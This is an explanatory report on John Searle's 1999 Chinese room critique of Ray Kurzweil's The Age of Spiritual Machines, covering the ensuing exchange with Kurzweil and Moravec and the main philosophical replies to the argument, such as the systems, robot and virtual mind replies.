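# Searle's Chinese room critique of Kurzweil's The Age of Spiritual Machines, and the exchange that followed

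## The book, the review and the replies, 1998 to 2002

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that computers would surpass human intelligence within a few decades, that people would move their minds onto computer hardware, and that most people would come to accept machines as conscious. John Searle, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books of 8 April 1999, under the title "I Married a Computer". He objected that running a program gives a computer no understanding or consciousness, however powerful the computer is. He supported this with the Chinese room, a thought experiment he had first published in 1980. Kurzweil replied in the same journal in May 1999, at greater length on the web, and again in *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (2002), a volume that also included criticism from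 Searle and three others.

### What Kurzweil predicted

Kurzweil was an engineer who had built machines that read print aloud to blind people. In an earlier book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), he had predicted to within a year when a computer would beat the world chess champion. He offered that success as a reason to believe his new forecasts. Talbott (1999) observed with some dismay in *Where Shall the Mind Look for Itself?* that many reviewers accepted it as one.

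Kurzweil's forecasts start from Moore's Law, the observation by Gordon Moore of Intel that computing power grows exponentially. In Searle's version, the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every two years. Kurzweil counts about thirty-two doublings since the first computers of the 1940s, a gain of roughly four billion times. He expects silicon chips to reach their physical limits around 2020 and some other technology to continue the growth. He bases this on a generalisation of his own, the "Law of Accelerating Returns", which he applies to evolution as well as to engineering. In Talbott's summary, Kurzweil predicts that by 2029, $1000 will buy the computing capacity of a thousand human brains, and that by the end of the century a single machine intelligence will surpass all unaided human minds combined.

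Kurzweil argues that more computing power can bring more intelligence because intelligence consists in having the right formulas and applying them repeatedly until the problem is solved. Faster computers can do the repetition, but somebody still has to find the formulas. In his letter to The New York Review of Books of 20 May 1999, he says that engineers will find them by reverse engineering the brain, which means examining it in microscopic detail, working out how it organises its processes, and building machines on the same plan. He calls this his primary thesis and complains that Searle hardly mentions it. Searle replied that the book contains almost nothing about how the brain works and a great deal about the advantages of fast hardware. Kurzweil's complaint was partly justified, because Searle's review discusses brain scanning as a way to copy a person, but not as a way for engineers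 to learn how to design an intelligence.

The third main forecast is that people will be copied into electronic circuits. A scan records someone's entire brain and nervous system, experts work out the programs the brain runs, and a circuit then runs those programs together with the person's "database". The circuit is faster and more reliable than neurons, and its parts are easier to replace. Nanotechnology, which builds objects atom by atom, supplies a new body. Since the person is now software, a stored copy can restore them if an accident destroys them, and Kurzweil writes that immortality will be a matter of making backups often enough. He recognises the obvious puzzle of which one is the original person if the old body is still alive after the transfer. Searle added the case of a million copies and asked which of them would own the person's house.

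The title of the book comes from the last forecast. By "spiritual" Kurzweil means conscious, and according to Searle he says so explicitly. Searle reported this forecast in two ways. In the April review he wrote that Kurzweil predicts only that machines will claim to be conscious and that people will largely believe them, and does not claim to know that they will be conscious. In his May reply he listed among the book's theses that there will be "overwhelming evidence that computers are conscious", but the words he quoted in support, about there no longer being any clear distinction between humans and computers, do not go that far. Talbott's summary and Kurzweil's own letter both agree with the weaker April version. In the letter, Kurzweil denies that subjective experience can be measured objectively. The weaker version is therefore the safer reading, although the book's title suggests a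 stronger claim.

### Searle, the 1980 paper and the Turing test

Searle made his name in the philosophy of language with *Speech Acts* (1969), then turned to the mind and social institutions. He was on the Berkeley faculty from 1959 to 2019, the year the university stripped him of his emeritus status after finding that he had violated its sexual harassment policies (Daily Nous, *John Searle (1932-2025)*). He died on 17 September 2025 (Kuhn, *John Searle (1932-2025)*, 2025), aged 93 (Semafor, *'Chinese room' philosopher John Searle dies*, 30 September 2025).

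The review builds on Searle's *Minds, Brains and Programs*, which *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published in 1980 with 27 commentaries and Searle's replies. Searle was answering a claim, which some AI researchers had begun to make in the late 1970s, that certain programs literally understood stories. According to the entry *The Chinese Room Argument* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roger Schank's group at Yale had written programs that answered questions in English using "scripts", stored outlines of familiar situations. Searle gave the example of a man who orders a hamburger in a restaurant, is served a burnt one, and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a program with a restaurant script could answer that he did not, although the story doesn't include that detail. Searle thought that such a program understood nothing, and he devised the Chinese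 room to show why.

Searle imagines himself, an English speaker who knows no Chinese, shut in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. Slips of paper with more characters come in under the door. He matches the characters by shape, follows the rules, and passes other characters back out. Unknown to him, the incoming slips are questions and the outgoing ones are answers, good enough that anyone outside would think a Chinese speaker had written them. The rule book is a program, and he is doing by hand what a computer does when it runs one, yet he still does not understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that if following the program does not make him understand Chinese, it does not make any other computer understand it either, because a computer has nothing to work with that he lacks.

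The British mathematician Alan Turing had already described a person doing a computer's work in 1948. His "paper machine" was a program in ordinary language that a person carries out step by step, without needing to know what it is for. Two years later Turing proposed what is now called the Turing test, in which a judge converses in writing with a machine and a human being, without seeing either, and has to say which is which. Turing held that if the judge cannot tell, the machine should count as intelligent. Searle designed his room to pass this test. If he is right that passing takes no understanding, the test does not measure understanding, though it may still measure something else.

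Searle's 1980 argument concerned understanding, but by 1999 he was using the same thought experiment against machine consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the original argument does not directly support this use. One could hold that a program can produce understanding without experience, or that a robot could have the consciousness of a dog and understand no language. Searle's further views about meaning tie understanding closely to consciousness, but a reader who does not share them can accept everything he says about the man in the room and still regard machine consciousness as an open question. This matters for the quarrel with Kurzweil because the review is chiefly about consciousness.

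### Two meanings of "strong AI"

Searle introduced the phrase "strong AI" into the debate in his 1980 paper as the name of a philosophical thesis. He defined it as the view that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind" and literally understands, so that running the right program is enough for having a mind. He had no objection to what he called weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

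That definition concerns whether a machine understands, not how well it performs. Strong AI in Searle's sense could still be false if a computer outdid every human being at every task but understood nothing. It could be true of a program that conversed only as well as a four-year-old, provided the program understood as much as the child does.

Engineers and forecasters tend to use "strong AI" in the other sense, to mean machine intelligence that matches or exceeds human performance, whether or not the machine has any conscious experience. Most of Kurzweil's predictions are about this kind of intelligence. In his letter of May 1999 he does not use the phrase, but he writes of reaching "human levels of intelligence" and of machines whose skills will grow in breadth and subtlety. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he uses "strong AI" to mean artificial intelligence that surpasses human intelligence.

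In their introduction to the 2002 volume, George Gilder and Jay Richards returned to a sense of "strong AI" close to Searle's. They defined it as the claim that a computational process can produce consciousness if it is sufficiently able to alter or organise itself. This definition adds a condition on the process but is still about consciousness. The volume's subtitle sets Kurzweil against "the critics of strong AI", which presents him as defending a philosophical thesis, although most of his book is about what machines will do.

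In the review, Searle at least officially separated the question of what computers can do from the question of whether they are conscious. He wrote that he would assume, for the sake of argument, that computers can and will do everything Kurzweil expects of them. He did not deny that a machine could be conscious, only that a program could be enough to make it so. He considered the brain a biological machine and saw no objection in principle to artificial hardware that produced consciousness with some other chemistry. Semafor therefore overstates his position in reporting that the Chinese room was meant to show that AI could never be conscious.

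### From Lake Tahoe to the 2002 volume

Searle and Kurzweil were already arguing before the book came out. In September 1998 Kurzweil presented his case at Telecosm, a technology conference that Gilder, a writer on telecommunications, held at Lake Tahoe, and Searle was among those who responded. William Dembski, a mathematician, philosopher and leading proponent of intelligent design (the view that living things show evidence of a designer), recalls in *Are We Spiritual Machines?* that he moderated the discussion, but other accounts put him on the panel. He places the session in the autumn, during the home-run race between the baseball players Sammy Sosa and Mark McGwire, which fits a September date. The computer scientist Bill Joy, who later wrote a widely read warning about new technologies, also attended the conference. Searle and Kurzweil continued the argument in private letters that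 December.

The book appeared at the start of January 1999, and reviewers discussed the Chinese room from the first week. The philosopher Colin McGinn reviewed the book in *The New York Times Book Review* of 3 January, together with one by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who held similar views to Kurzweil's. This report knows McGinn's review only through a letter Moravec wrote against it four days later. In *Letter re. "Hello, HAL", NYT Book Review, 3 Jan 1999*, Moravec (1999) quotes McGinn as calling Searle's room a "devastating" argument against machine understanding, and the last chapter of Moravec's book "bizarre and incomprehensible". Moravec replied that computer scientists find the argument absurd.

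Searle's review followed in the issue of 8 April. After sardonically summarizing the forecasts, he turned to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He used a chess-playing version of the Chinese room to argue that Deep Blue had not been thinking about chess. He then accused Kurzweil of failing to distinguish between simulating a process and producing the real thing, and between features an object has in itself and those it has only because people treat it in a certain way.

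He also pointed out that Kurzweil had clearly misstated the Church-Turing thesis, a basic principle of the theory of computation. In Kurzweil's wording, every problem that a human being can solve reduces to a set of algorithms. The actual thesis is that any problem with an algorithmic solution can be solved on a Turing machine, Turing's idealised symbol-handling computer. It leaves open whether everything people do has an algorithmic solution. The mistake matters because Kurzweil's wording would come close to making human and machine intelligence equivalent by definition.

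Reviewers trained in philosophy mostly criticized this side of the book. Diane Proudfoot, writing in *Science* on 30 April, found Kurzweil a poor historian and philosopher whose errors gave her "little confidence in his imaginings about the future" (quoted by Talbott). Talbott himself complained that Kurzweil moves from computational power to mental power without seeming to notice that the step needs an argument. But he also found it remarkable that so many other reviewers had treated the predictions with respect, which he believed would have been unthinkable twenty or thirty years earlier.

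Moravec wrote a second letter, this time against Searle. Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, reuses whole passages of his January letter to the *Times*. He maintains that whatever understanding the room has lies in the changing pattern of symbols on its paper, not in the man's head. The copy on his university page is dated 7 January 1999, three months before the issue it answers, and that date was probably carried over from the earlier letter. A note on the copy on Kurzweil's website, *Letter from Hans Moravec*, says that *The New York Review of Books* originally published it on 25 March 1999. That is also earlier than the issue of 8 April, though a magazine can reach its readers before its cover date, and 25 March may be the day Moravec sent the letter. The exchange on the review that the journal later printed included no letter from him,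 so it is safe to say only that he sent one.

The exchange ran in the issue of 20 May. Kurzweil opened by saying that Searle had attacked a "distorted caricature" of his book. Searle replied with a list of five theses, most of them with page references: the downloading of minds, the rebuilding of bodies, immortality by backup, overwhelming evidence of conscious computers, and virtual sex. He wrote that Kurzweil had disputed none of these and so had conceded by his silence that the summary was right. That inference was hasty, because Kurzweil's letter was short, and in it he said he had no room to deal with all of Searle's errors and directed readers to a much longer answer on his company's website. But the quotations do show that Searle had not made up the more startling claims.

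Searle and Kurzweil disagreed directly over the book's text only once, about Deep Blue. Kurzweil denied that he had offered the machine as evidence of superior intelligence and said he had used it to show how differently people and the computers of the day play chess. Searle replied by citing the next page of the book, where Kurzweil writes that "one could say" Deep Blue was thinking through its moves while Kasparov had little time to think. Each man had a passage that supported him. Kurzweil's wording is hedged, and it reads more like a retort to people who dismiss the machine as a number cruncher than a considered theory of what it was doing.

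Dembski published his own attack on the book, "Are We Spiritual Machines?", in the religious journal *First Things* in October 1999. Richards used the same title for the collection he edited for the Discovery Institute, a Seattle think tank best known for promoting intelligent design. In *One Half an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier on the website Edge, Kurzweil said the collection would appear in 2001 and referred readers to its essay answering Searle, "Locked in his Chinese Room". The collection came out in 2002 and included an abridged version of Dembski's article. The remaining critics in it were the biologists Michael Denton and Thomas Ray.

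## From symbols to meaning: the Chinese room and the chess room

Searle's case against Kurzweil's conscious machines, and therefore much of his review in The New York Review of Books, depends on the Chinese room argument. He describes the Chinese room only in a footnote and uses a version about chess in the main text. Later in the review, he denies that computation is enough to give a machine the brain's power to produce consciousness, and cites the Chinese room as having already settled the point.

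### The steps of the argument

The argument runs as follows.

1. A program consists entirely of rules for handling formal symbols. "Formal" means that whoever handles the symbols needs to recognise only their shapes.
2. A man who knows no Chinese could follow a program for answering questions in Chinese, and give answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding any Chinese.
3. No other computer running that program has anything relevant to understanding that the man lacks.
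4. So running a program is not by itself enough for understanding.

Searle does not state the third step in the footnote, but he needs it to generalize from one man to all computers. He had stated it in 1980, when he wrote that the computer "has nothing more than I have in the case where I understand nothing".

The words "by itself" limit the conclusion, since a computer might still understand Chinese because of something besides its program. But Searle has to rule out every possible program, because a single program that works would make strong AI, in his sense, true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues on his behalf that if strong AI is true, some program for Chinese gives understanding to anything that runs it. The man could run a program for Chinese and understand nothing, so strong AI is false. This follows only if he would understand nothing whichever program he ran, and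 not just with the restaurant scripts of the 1970s. Searle thought so, and wrote that he could have "any formal program you like" and still understand nothing.

Searle later restated the argument without the story. His 1990 version, reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, starts from three axioms: programs are formal, minds have mental contents, and syntax (the form of symbols and the rules for handling them) is not enough for semantics (what the symbols mean). It follows that programs are not enough for minds. The first two axioms are fairly uncontroversial, so the argument depends almost entirely on the third, which the story of the room is meant to support.

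### Deep Blue and the chess room

Kurzweil had written that one could say Deep Blue was thinking, so Searle explained in The New York Review of Books what the machine did. He said chess is mathematically trivial because each side can see the whole position and one could in principle work out every possible continuation. In practice there are far too many. Searle supposed that White has eight possible moves. If every later position also offered eight, there would be 64 positions after Black's reply and about 69 billion after twelve moves, counting both sides. A good human player might consider a few hundred positions.

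According to press accounts that Searle cites, Deep Blue searched twelve levels deep, counting each side's move as one level, and in some positions searched as far as forty moves ahead. It could examine 200 million positions a second, so it would get through the 69 billion positions in just under six minutes.

Most of these lines of play stop before anybody has won, so the programmers gave the program a scoring function, a formula that assigns a number to the position where each line stops. The number is low if the machine has lost its queen and high if it has taken its opponent's. It also depends on how many moves are available and where the pawns stand. IBM kept the details secret but claimed to use about 8,000 factors. The program then works backwards, giving each earlier position a number that depends on the positions it leads to, and selects the move with the highest number. Searle concludes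 that Kasparov's real opponent was the team of engineers and programmers.

The machine can follow this procedure without knowing that its symbols stand for chess pieces. Searle imagines a man who cannot play chess, locked in a room with a rule book. He receives symbols that represent positions on a board, though he does not know this. He looks up what to do and passes other symbols back. If the rule book is good enough, he wins, and people outside say he understands chess. Searle says they are wrong, and that if running the program does not make the man understand chess, it does not by itself make any other computer understand chess.

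The chess room is close to Turing's paper machine, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also played chess. Its operator need not even know that the strings he writes down, such as "N-QB7", are chess moves. The entry asks whether the operator would know how to play chess, or whether the player would be the system made up of him, the manuals and the paper.

Searle adds that, as far as the computer is concerned, its symbols could represent baseball plays, dance steps, numbers or nothing at all. This goes too far if it means that any interpretation fits equally well. Anyone can read Deep Blue's output as baseball, but the result would not describe a possible baseball game, because the program's rules for transforming symbols match the rules of chess. Only something with the same structure as chess would fit. Searle can reply that even a perfect fit means something only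 to a person who notices it, and that Deep Blue does not notice anything.

Chess is a weaker example for Searle than Chinese. Hamburgers exist apart from the word for them, and the man in the room can't learn what one tastes like from rules for combining characters. But a knight in chess is more or less whatever moves as a knight does. A system that handles the rules correctly has most of what there is to know about knights, and one could reasonably say that the chess room as a whole plays chess. The remaining difference, which Searle puts first, is that Kasparov was consciously looking at a board and thinking about his next move. Deep Blue probably had no such experience, but the chess room adds little to that point about consciousness.

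### Whether the argument is circular

In his letter to The New York Review of Books, Kurzweil first objected that Searle had assumed his conclusion. In Kurzweil's account, Searle starts by assuming that the man understands nothing because "he is just a computer", and then concludes, "no surprise", that the computer understands nothing.

Searle sets up the chess room by saying that the man in it does not know how to play chess. He later writes that the man "understands nothing of chess, he is just a computer". The second half of that sentence can be read as the reason for the first, but the man's ignorance is a premise of the story and does not depend on any view about computers.

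In his reply, Searle claims that he does not understand Chinese and that he could not come to understand it by carrying out a program. The first claim is true of him. The second is a prediction, and a few critics have disputed it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Larry Hauser accused Searle of concluding too quickly that he understood nothing just because that seemed obvious to him. Tim Crane thought that a man who had memorised the rules and then lived among Chinese people would soon realise what the symbols meant. But Crane admits that the man's understanding would not come from the program alone, since he would learn by watching the world around him.

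Most critics accept the prediction, and so does Kurzweil when he argues that the understanding is somewhere other than in the man. His charge of circularity therefore fails in the form he gave it. Searle's argument is weaker where it claims that no other computer has anything relevant that the man lacks.

Another computer might have contact with the world. According to the robot reply, a computer with cameras, microphones and limbs could attach meanings to its symbols as a child does, by seeing and handling things. Searle answers that a camera only supplies more symbols. If the man in the room also received digits from a camera, he would have more work to do but would understand no more than before. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objects that this shows only that a man in the middle is the wrong kind of link between symbols and things, and that other links might be the right kind. Fodor may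 be right, but the robot reply still cannot save strong AI in Searle's sense, because it makes meaning depend on something outside the program.

### The systems reply

In his letter, Kurzweil mainly objects that the man is only a small part of a system, like a computer's central processing unit, which carries out instructions. He argues that the understanding is spread across the program and the billions of notes the man would have to make while following it. "I understand English," Kurzweil writes, "but none of my neurons do."

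Moravec also locates the understanding in the symbols on the paper. He says that computer scientists treat patterns as meaningful every day, and that the same kind of pattern in a computer's memory may stand for a number, a string of text, a snippet of sound or, in a robot, a belief. Searle could use this example himself, because if the same pattern can stand for either a number or a sound, the pattern alone does not determine its meaning, and somebody has to interpret it. Moravec thinks that a sufficiently capable machine could interpret itself. He may be right, but people do the interpreting in all his examples from ordinary computing.

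The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Kurzweil among many defenders of the systems reply, with Ned Block, Copeland, Daniel Dennett and others. It cites his 2002 essay, where he says that the man in the room is only an implementer and of no significance, and that a system with the apparent capacity to understand Chinese would have to understand it. Under the brain simulator reply, which concerns a program that copies the nerve firings of a Chinese speaker, the entry reports his attempt to turn Searle's argument against brains. Under syntax and semantics, it reports his view that ordinary symbol-handling computers are a red herring, since future machines will use "massively parallel" methods more like those of neural networks. This view is in some tension with the systems reply. If a symbol-handling system could understand, as defenders of that reply hold, Kurzweil does not need to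 argue that future machines will be something else.

Searle replied that Kurzweil's objection missed the point. He argued that the man does not understand Chinese because he cannot get from the syntax to the semantics, and that if the man cannot do it, neither can the whole computer. Searle also denied having claimed that a man could carry out the billions of steps involved. The example was meant to show that handling symbols does not amount to meaning, however many steps there are.

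This reply gives a reason for extending the man's failure to the whole system, because the system has only more symbols and more rules. But it relies on the principle that syntax is never enough for semantics, which Searle introduced the room to support. Kurzweil and Moravec deny that the room supports this principle, because they think the system in the room understands. Searle cannot use the principle to show that the system does not understand unless he has other support for it. Kurzweil was therefore right to complain of circularity here, though he looked for it in the wrong place.

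Formal logic offers some independent support for Searle's view. A logician first lays down rules for combining symbols and only afterwards says what, if anything, the symbols stand for. The rules work the same way under any interpretation or none. Searle appealed to this when he wrote in 1989 that formal symbols have no meaning unless someone outside the system gives it to them. This is plainly true of symbols on a logician's page, but his critics doubt that it is true of a running machine, in which the symbols are physical states that cause other physical states.

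### If the man memorises everything

Searle gave a different answer to the systems reply in 1980. He imagined the man memorising the rule book and the Chinese symbols and doing all the calculations in his head. The man could then work outdoors, and the whole system would be inside him. He would still understand no Chinese, and Searle concluded that the system would not understand any either, "because the system is just a part of him".

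In a 2002 paper, the philosopher Jack Copeland accused Searle of arguing from part to whole. The man may fail to understand Chinese while the man, the rule book and the notes together succeed. Having the man memorise the program is a good answer to this charge, because he is then no longer only a part of the system. But Searle must then infer that nothing inside the man understands Chinese because the man himself does not, and that inference is also unreliable. In Copeland's example, parts of the mind solve tensor equations so that a person can catch a cricket ball, though most people who catch cricket balls could not solve a tensor equation on paper. Something inside the man might likewise understand Chinese even though he does not.

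Searle might answer that a brain solves equations only in a manner of speaking, whereas understanding has to be literal. That would defend his conclusion, but it would rely on his view of what understanding is, and the memorising would add nothing.

In 1980 Searle considered the suggestion that the man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He replied that they are not even remotely alike, because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". This describes the Chinese subsystem from the point of view of the man operating it. A defender of the systems reply would expect the subsystem's knowledge of hamburgers to appear in its Chinese answers to questions about them, and Searle himself stipulates that those answers are as good as a native speaker's. He refuses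 to count good answers as evidence, since the adequacy of the Turing test is one of the points at issue. Searle accuses his opponents of begging the question, a charge they can also make against him.

Searle also thought that the systems reply would imply that minds are everywhere. In a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says that his stomach does information processing at some level of description. If an input, an output and a program in between were enough for a mind, his stomach would have one. This is a fair warning against counting every information processor as a thinker, but it does not apply to Kurzweil, who credits the room with understanding because it can hold a convincing conversation in Chinese.

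A more basic complaint is that the thought experiment doesn't follow Searle's own method, which is to test a theory of mind by asking what it would be like if one's own mind worked as the theory says all minds do. As the philosopher John Haugeland pointed out, the man in the room instead uses his mind to consciously carry out the operations that are supposed to produce another mind. The theory never implied that he would feel any understanding while doing this.

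### A second mind in the same head

The virtual mind reply, suggested in 1980 by Marvin Minsky and separately by Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, takes this further. According to the reply, a running program may create a new agent that is neither the man nor the whole collection of man, rules and paper. Similarly, one machine can run two video game characters with different abilities, and neither character is identical with the machine. The question for strong AI is then whether running the program creates any understanding of Chinese, regardless of whether the man understands it.

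The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the philosopher David Cole's argument that if anybody understands the questions put to the Chinese room, it is not Searle. Searle's original program answered a few questions about a man in a restaurant, but a program that could pass an unrestricted Turing test would also have to answer questions such as how tall it is, where it lives and what it had for breakfast. The answers in Chinese would not be Searle's, because they would not reflect his memories, beliefs or desires, and the only part of his character that would help produce them is his industriousness.

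Cole adds a case in which one program answers in both Chinese and Korean. Each speaker denies knowing the other's language, and they give conflicting accounts of their pasts. They cannot both be the man, or both be the system, because one person cannot have two incompatible sets of beliefs and memories. So if there are any minds here, there are two, and neither is the man's.

Cole's argument weakens the thought experiment, though it does not prove that the program creates a mind. Searle and believers in virtual minds both expect the man to report that he understands nothing, Searle because he thinks nothing in the room understands, and the believers because they think the understanding belongs to somebody else. The man's ignorance therefore gives no reason to prefer either view, even after he has memorised the whole program. But Cole's conclusion is conditional, and a defender of Searle can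 say that there is no second person, only a string of characters that reads as though there were one. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose found it very implausible that carrying out an algorithm should produce a disembodied understanding that does not affect the consciousness of the person carrying it out.

Searle's appeal to subsystems does not fully answer this, since he again judges the Chinese speaker by what the English speaker knows. He could still be right that there is no Chinese speaker, but he needs a reason other than the man's ignorance of Chinese.

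### Shaffer's objection

Shaffer (2009), in *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*, looked for the exact place where that reason is missing. He spells out the details of the story, such as the man's ignorance of Chinese, the rules in English and the perfect answers, and grants that they could all be true together. A critic cannot dispute them, because Searle made them up. Searle then needs the premise that, if the story is possible, syntax is not enough for mental content. Shaffer breaks this premise into two claims:

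- If the story is possible, then the man lacks the mental states of a native Chinese speaker.
- If the man lacks those mental states, then syntax is not sufficient for mental content.

He finds no fault with the claim about the man, but he calls the step from the man to syntax in general "Searle's mistake". Searle offers no substantial argument for that step, and calling it a logical truth, as Searle did in 1992, only asserts what the Chinese room argument was supposed to prove.

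Shaffer is equally critical of the usual versions of the systems reply, which hold that the room understands because its operations have the same structure as a native speaker's. They assume that structure is enough for understanding, which is the question in dispute. His own reply makes the weaker claim that the man's failure to understand Chinese does not show that syntax is never enough. He imagines a world that differs from ours, if at all, only in that its laws of nature make meaning emerge from any sufficiently rich system of syntax. The man's rules are not rich enough, so he understands no Chinese and everything in Searle's story is true, but a richer system would produce understanding. Shaffer argues that his claim follows because such a world involves no contradiction. Other properties, such as liquidity, emerge from parts that lack them, and he adds that the world he imagines may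 be the actual one.

Shaffer's example is less decisive than he suggests. The man in the story already answers as well as a fluent speaker, and Searle would give him the richer program and say that he still understood nothing. Shaffer in effect replies that in his world the man would understand, but we cannot tell from the story which of them is right. Searle could also point out that in Shaffer's world syntax produces meaning only with the help of a special law of nature, so syntax alone is still not enough.

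That second answer would preserve Searle's argument as literally stated but leave a stronger claim of his unsupported. In The New York Review of Books he usually says that running a program is not by itself sufficient to "guarantee" cognition, which is compatible with Shaffer's world. But he also says that increased computer power by itself brings us "not one bit closer" to a conscious machine. To support that claim, he needs to know that our world has no law of the kind Shaffer describes, and he cannot learn this from the Chinese room.

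Paul and Patricia Churchland had illustrated the same gap in *Scientific American* in 1990. They imagined someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and wrongly concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. The room stays dark because a hand cannot move a magnet nearly fast enough to produce visible light. In the same way, understanding may seem to be missing from Searle's room only because the example is too limited. The comparison does not show that computation produces understanding. Nobody has a theory connecting computation with meaning that is as good as the one physicists had connecting waves with light.

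### Putting the brain in the computer's place

In 2002 Kurzweil tried to show that Searle's argument would also prove that human brains understand nothing. Searle had written that a computer "succeeds by manipulating formal symbols" and that the symbols themselves are meaningless. Kurzweil replaced "computer" with "brain" and "symbols" with "neurotransmitter concentrations". Neurotransmitters are the chemicals nerve cells use to signal to one another, and they too mean nothing in themselves. Since brains obviously do understand things, Kurzweil argued, Searle's reasoning must be faulty.

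Replacing "symbols" with "neurotransmitter concentrations" does not refute Searle, because his argument depends on the premise that a program is purely formal, and he never says this about the brain. In the abstract of his 1980 paper, he assumes, as an empirical fact, that certain brain processes are enough to produce intentionality, the property a mental state has of being about something. Neurotransmitters have physical effects, and in his view some of those effects produce understanding. A formal symbol has no such effects, since it is the same symbol whether it consists of ink, voltages or pebbles.

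Kurzweil's version does work against the cruder argument that a machine cannot think because nothing in its parts looks like thought. Searle's rhetoric sometimes resembles this argument. In the *Monadology*, Leibniz imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill. A visitor who walked inside would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing to explain a perception. Searle's description of Deep Blue has some of the same effect, because it covers positions and scores for a page and includes nothing that looks like thought. A similar description of Kasparov's brain would not include anything that looks like thought either. Cole imagined that each of his own neurons was conscious and knew that it was being doused with chemicals and releasing them onto its neighbours. He thought such neurons would find it implausible that together they understood English. Anyone who counts the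 absence of meaning in the parts against a computer should therefore count it against a brain too.

Searle can avoid this comparison only by distinguishing the formal from the physical, and that distinction is less clear for a running computer than for a program. Dennett pointed out that a program on a shelf cannot cause anything, not even simple addition. It has to run, and a machine that runs it is as physical as a brain. The philosopher David Chalmers made the point with a parody: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake.

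The parody helps Searle more than Chalmers intended. A cake is crumbly because of the flour and butter as well as the recipe, and Searle agrees that the right materials could produce a mind. He denies only that the program would be enough whatever the materials. In 2010 he explained that "the same program" covers every physical system that carries out the same steps, so describing the program leaves out whatever is special about any one system. Electronic circuits might happen to have the brain's power to produce understanding. If they did, the understanding would be due to the circuits, and a man running the same program with pencil and paper would still lack it.

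But the systems reply disputes whether a man with pencil and paper would lack understanding. Searle's 1980 answer to the brain simulator reply returns to the same dispute. He imagined a man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain, until the right answer came out at the end. He wrote that the man obviously does not understand Chinese, "and neither do the water pipes". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the argument now depends on the intuition that waterworks do not understand things, rather than on what the man fails to understand, since he is only helping the system to run. Kurzweil's substitution gives a reason to distrust that intuition, because somebody who knew only the chemistry of brains would probably say that brains do not understand things either.

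## Whether fluent conversation requires understanding

Searle stipulates that the Chinese room answers questions as well as a native speaker does. Kurzweil thought this stipulation ruined the argument. In his letter to The New York Review of Books, he accused Searle of a "basic contradiction" in supposing that the computer does not understand Chinese and yet can answer questions in Chinese convincingly. Anything that did not understand a human language, he wrote, would "quickly be unmasked by a competent interlocutor".

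### The charge of contradiction

Kurzweil's objection runs as follows.

1. The room answers any question in Chinese convincingly.
2. Only a system that understands Chinese could do that.
3. So the room understands Chinese.

Searle accepts that the room gives convincing answers but denies that it understands Chinese. He can hold both views without contradiction because he rejects Kurzweil's premise that only understanding could produce such answers, and he offers the room as a counterexample.

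Whether Kurzweil's premise is true depends on what "understand" means. A teacher who says that a pupil understands long division usually means that she can divide numbers she has not seen before and spot a mistake in someone else's working. If understanding Chinese is this kind of ability, the premise is nearly true by definition, and the room as Searle describes it understands Chinese. If understanding means consciously grasping what the words mean, the premise is the much stronger claim that nothing without conscious experience could talk so well, and Kurzweil gives no argument for that in his letter.

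Kurzweil could say that by "understanding" he only meant competence. But Searle argues that the room lacks meaning as well as conscious experience. In his reply he wrote that handling symbols does not amount to meaning or thought content, "conscious or unconscious". Someone in a dreamless sleep still knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, and Searle thinks the room lacks even this knowledge. To answer him, Kurzweil would have to show that anything able to converse also knows what its words mean, not merely that people would ordinarily call this ability understanding.

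In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that makes it hard to show that fluent conversation requires understanding. Blockhead, as philosophers call it, mimics intelligence by looking up its replies in a gigantic table of inputs and outputs. If the table covered every possible conversation, Blockhead's replies would never reveal the mimicry. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses Blockhead as an example of a system with no understanding at all.

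Kurzweil could reply that nobody will ever build a machine that looks up its answers in a table. Five minutes of sensible conversation can go in more ways than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no table could hold them all. A machine small enough to exist has to work out its answers, and perhaps it cannot do so without understanding what it is talking about. This premise is better than the one in his letter because it concerns machines that people could build and examine, but it leaves open how large such a machine would have to be.

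### The argument from scale

Kurzweil answered that a program able to converse fluently would have to be as complex as a human brain. He wrote in the letter that the program would fill billions of pages and that the man would spend millions of years following it. Moravec estimated that each second of genuinely intelligent conversation would take perhaps 50,000 years of work and billions of scratch notes. Kurzweil also imagined dividing the work among a hundred trillion people living on ten thousand Earths. The total matches a common estimate of the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, in a human brain.

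Kurzweil made the same point with a parody. In his version of the room, the man has a mechanical typewriter with Chinese characters on its keys, altered so that when he types a question, it prints the answer. The man knows no Chinese, and nobody would say a typewriter does, so it seems that nothing in the room understands. But changing a few linkages could not make a typewriter answer questions. The linkages would have to be as intricate as a brain, and then it would no longer be obvious that the typewriter understood nothing. Kurzweil thinks Searle's "rule book" misleads in the same way, because the phrase suggests a book small enough to carry.

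The parody is a fair warning about relying on intuition. Readers who feel sure that the room understands nothing are probably picturing a man, a book and some boxes. They have no experience of anything like the system that fluent conversation would require, so it would be reasonable for them to feel less sure.

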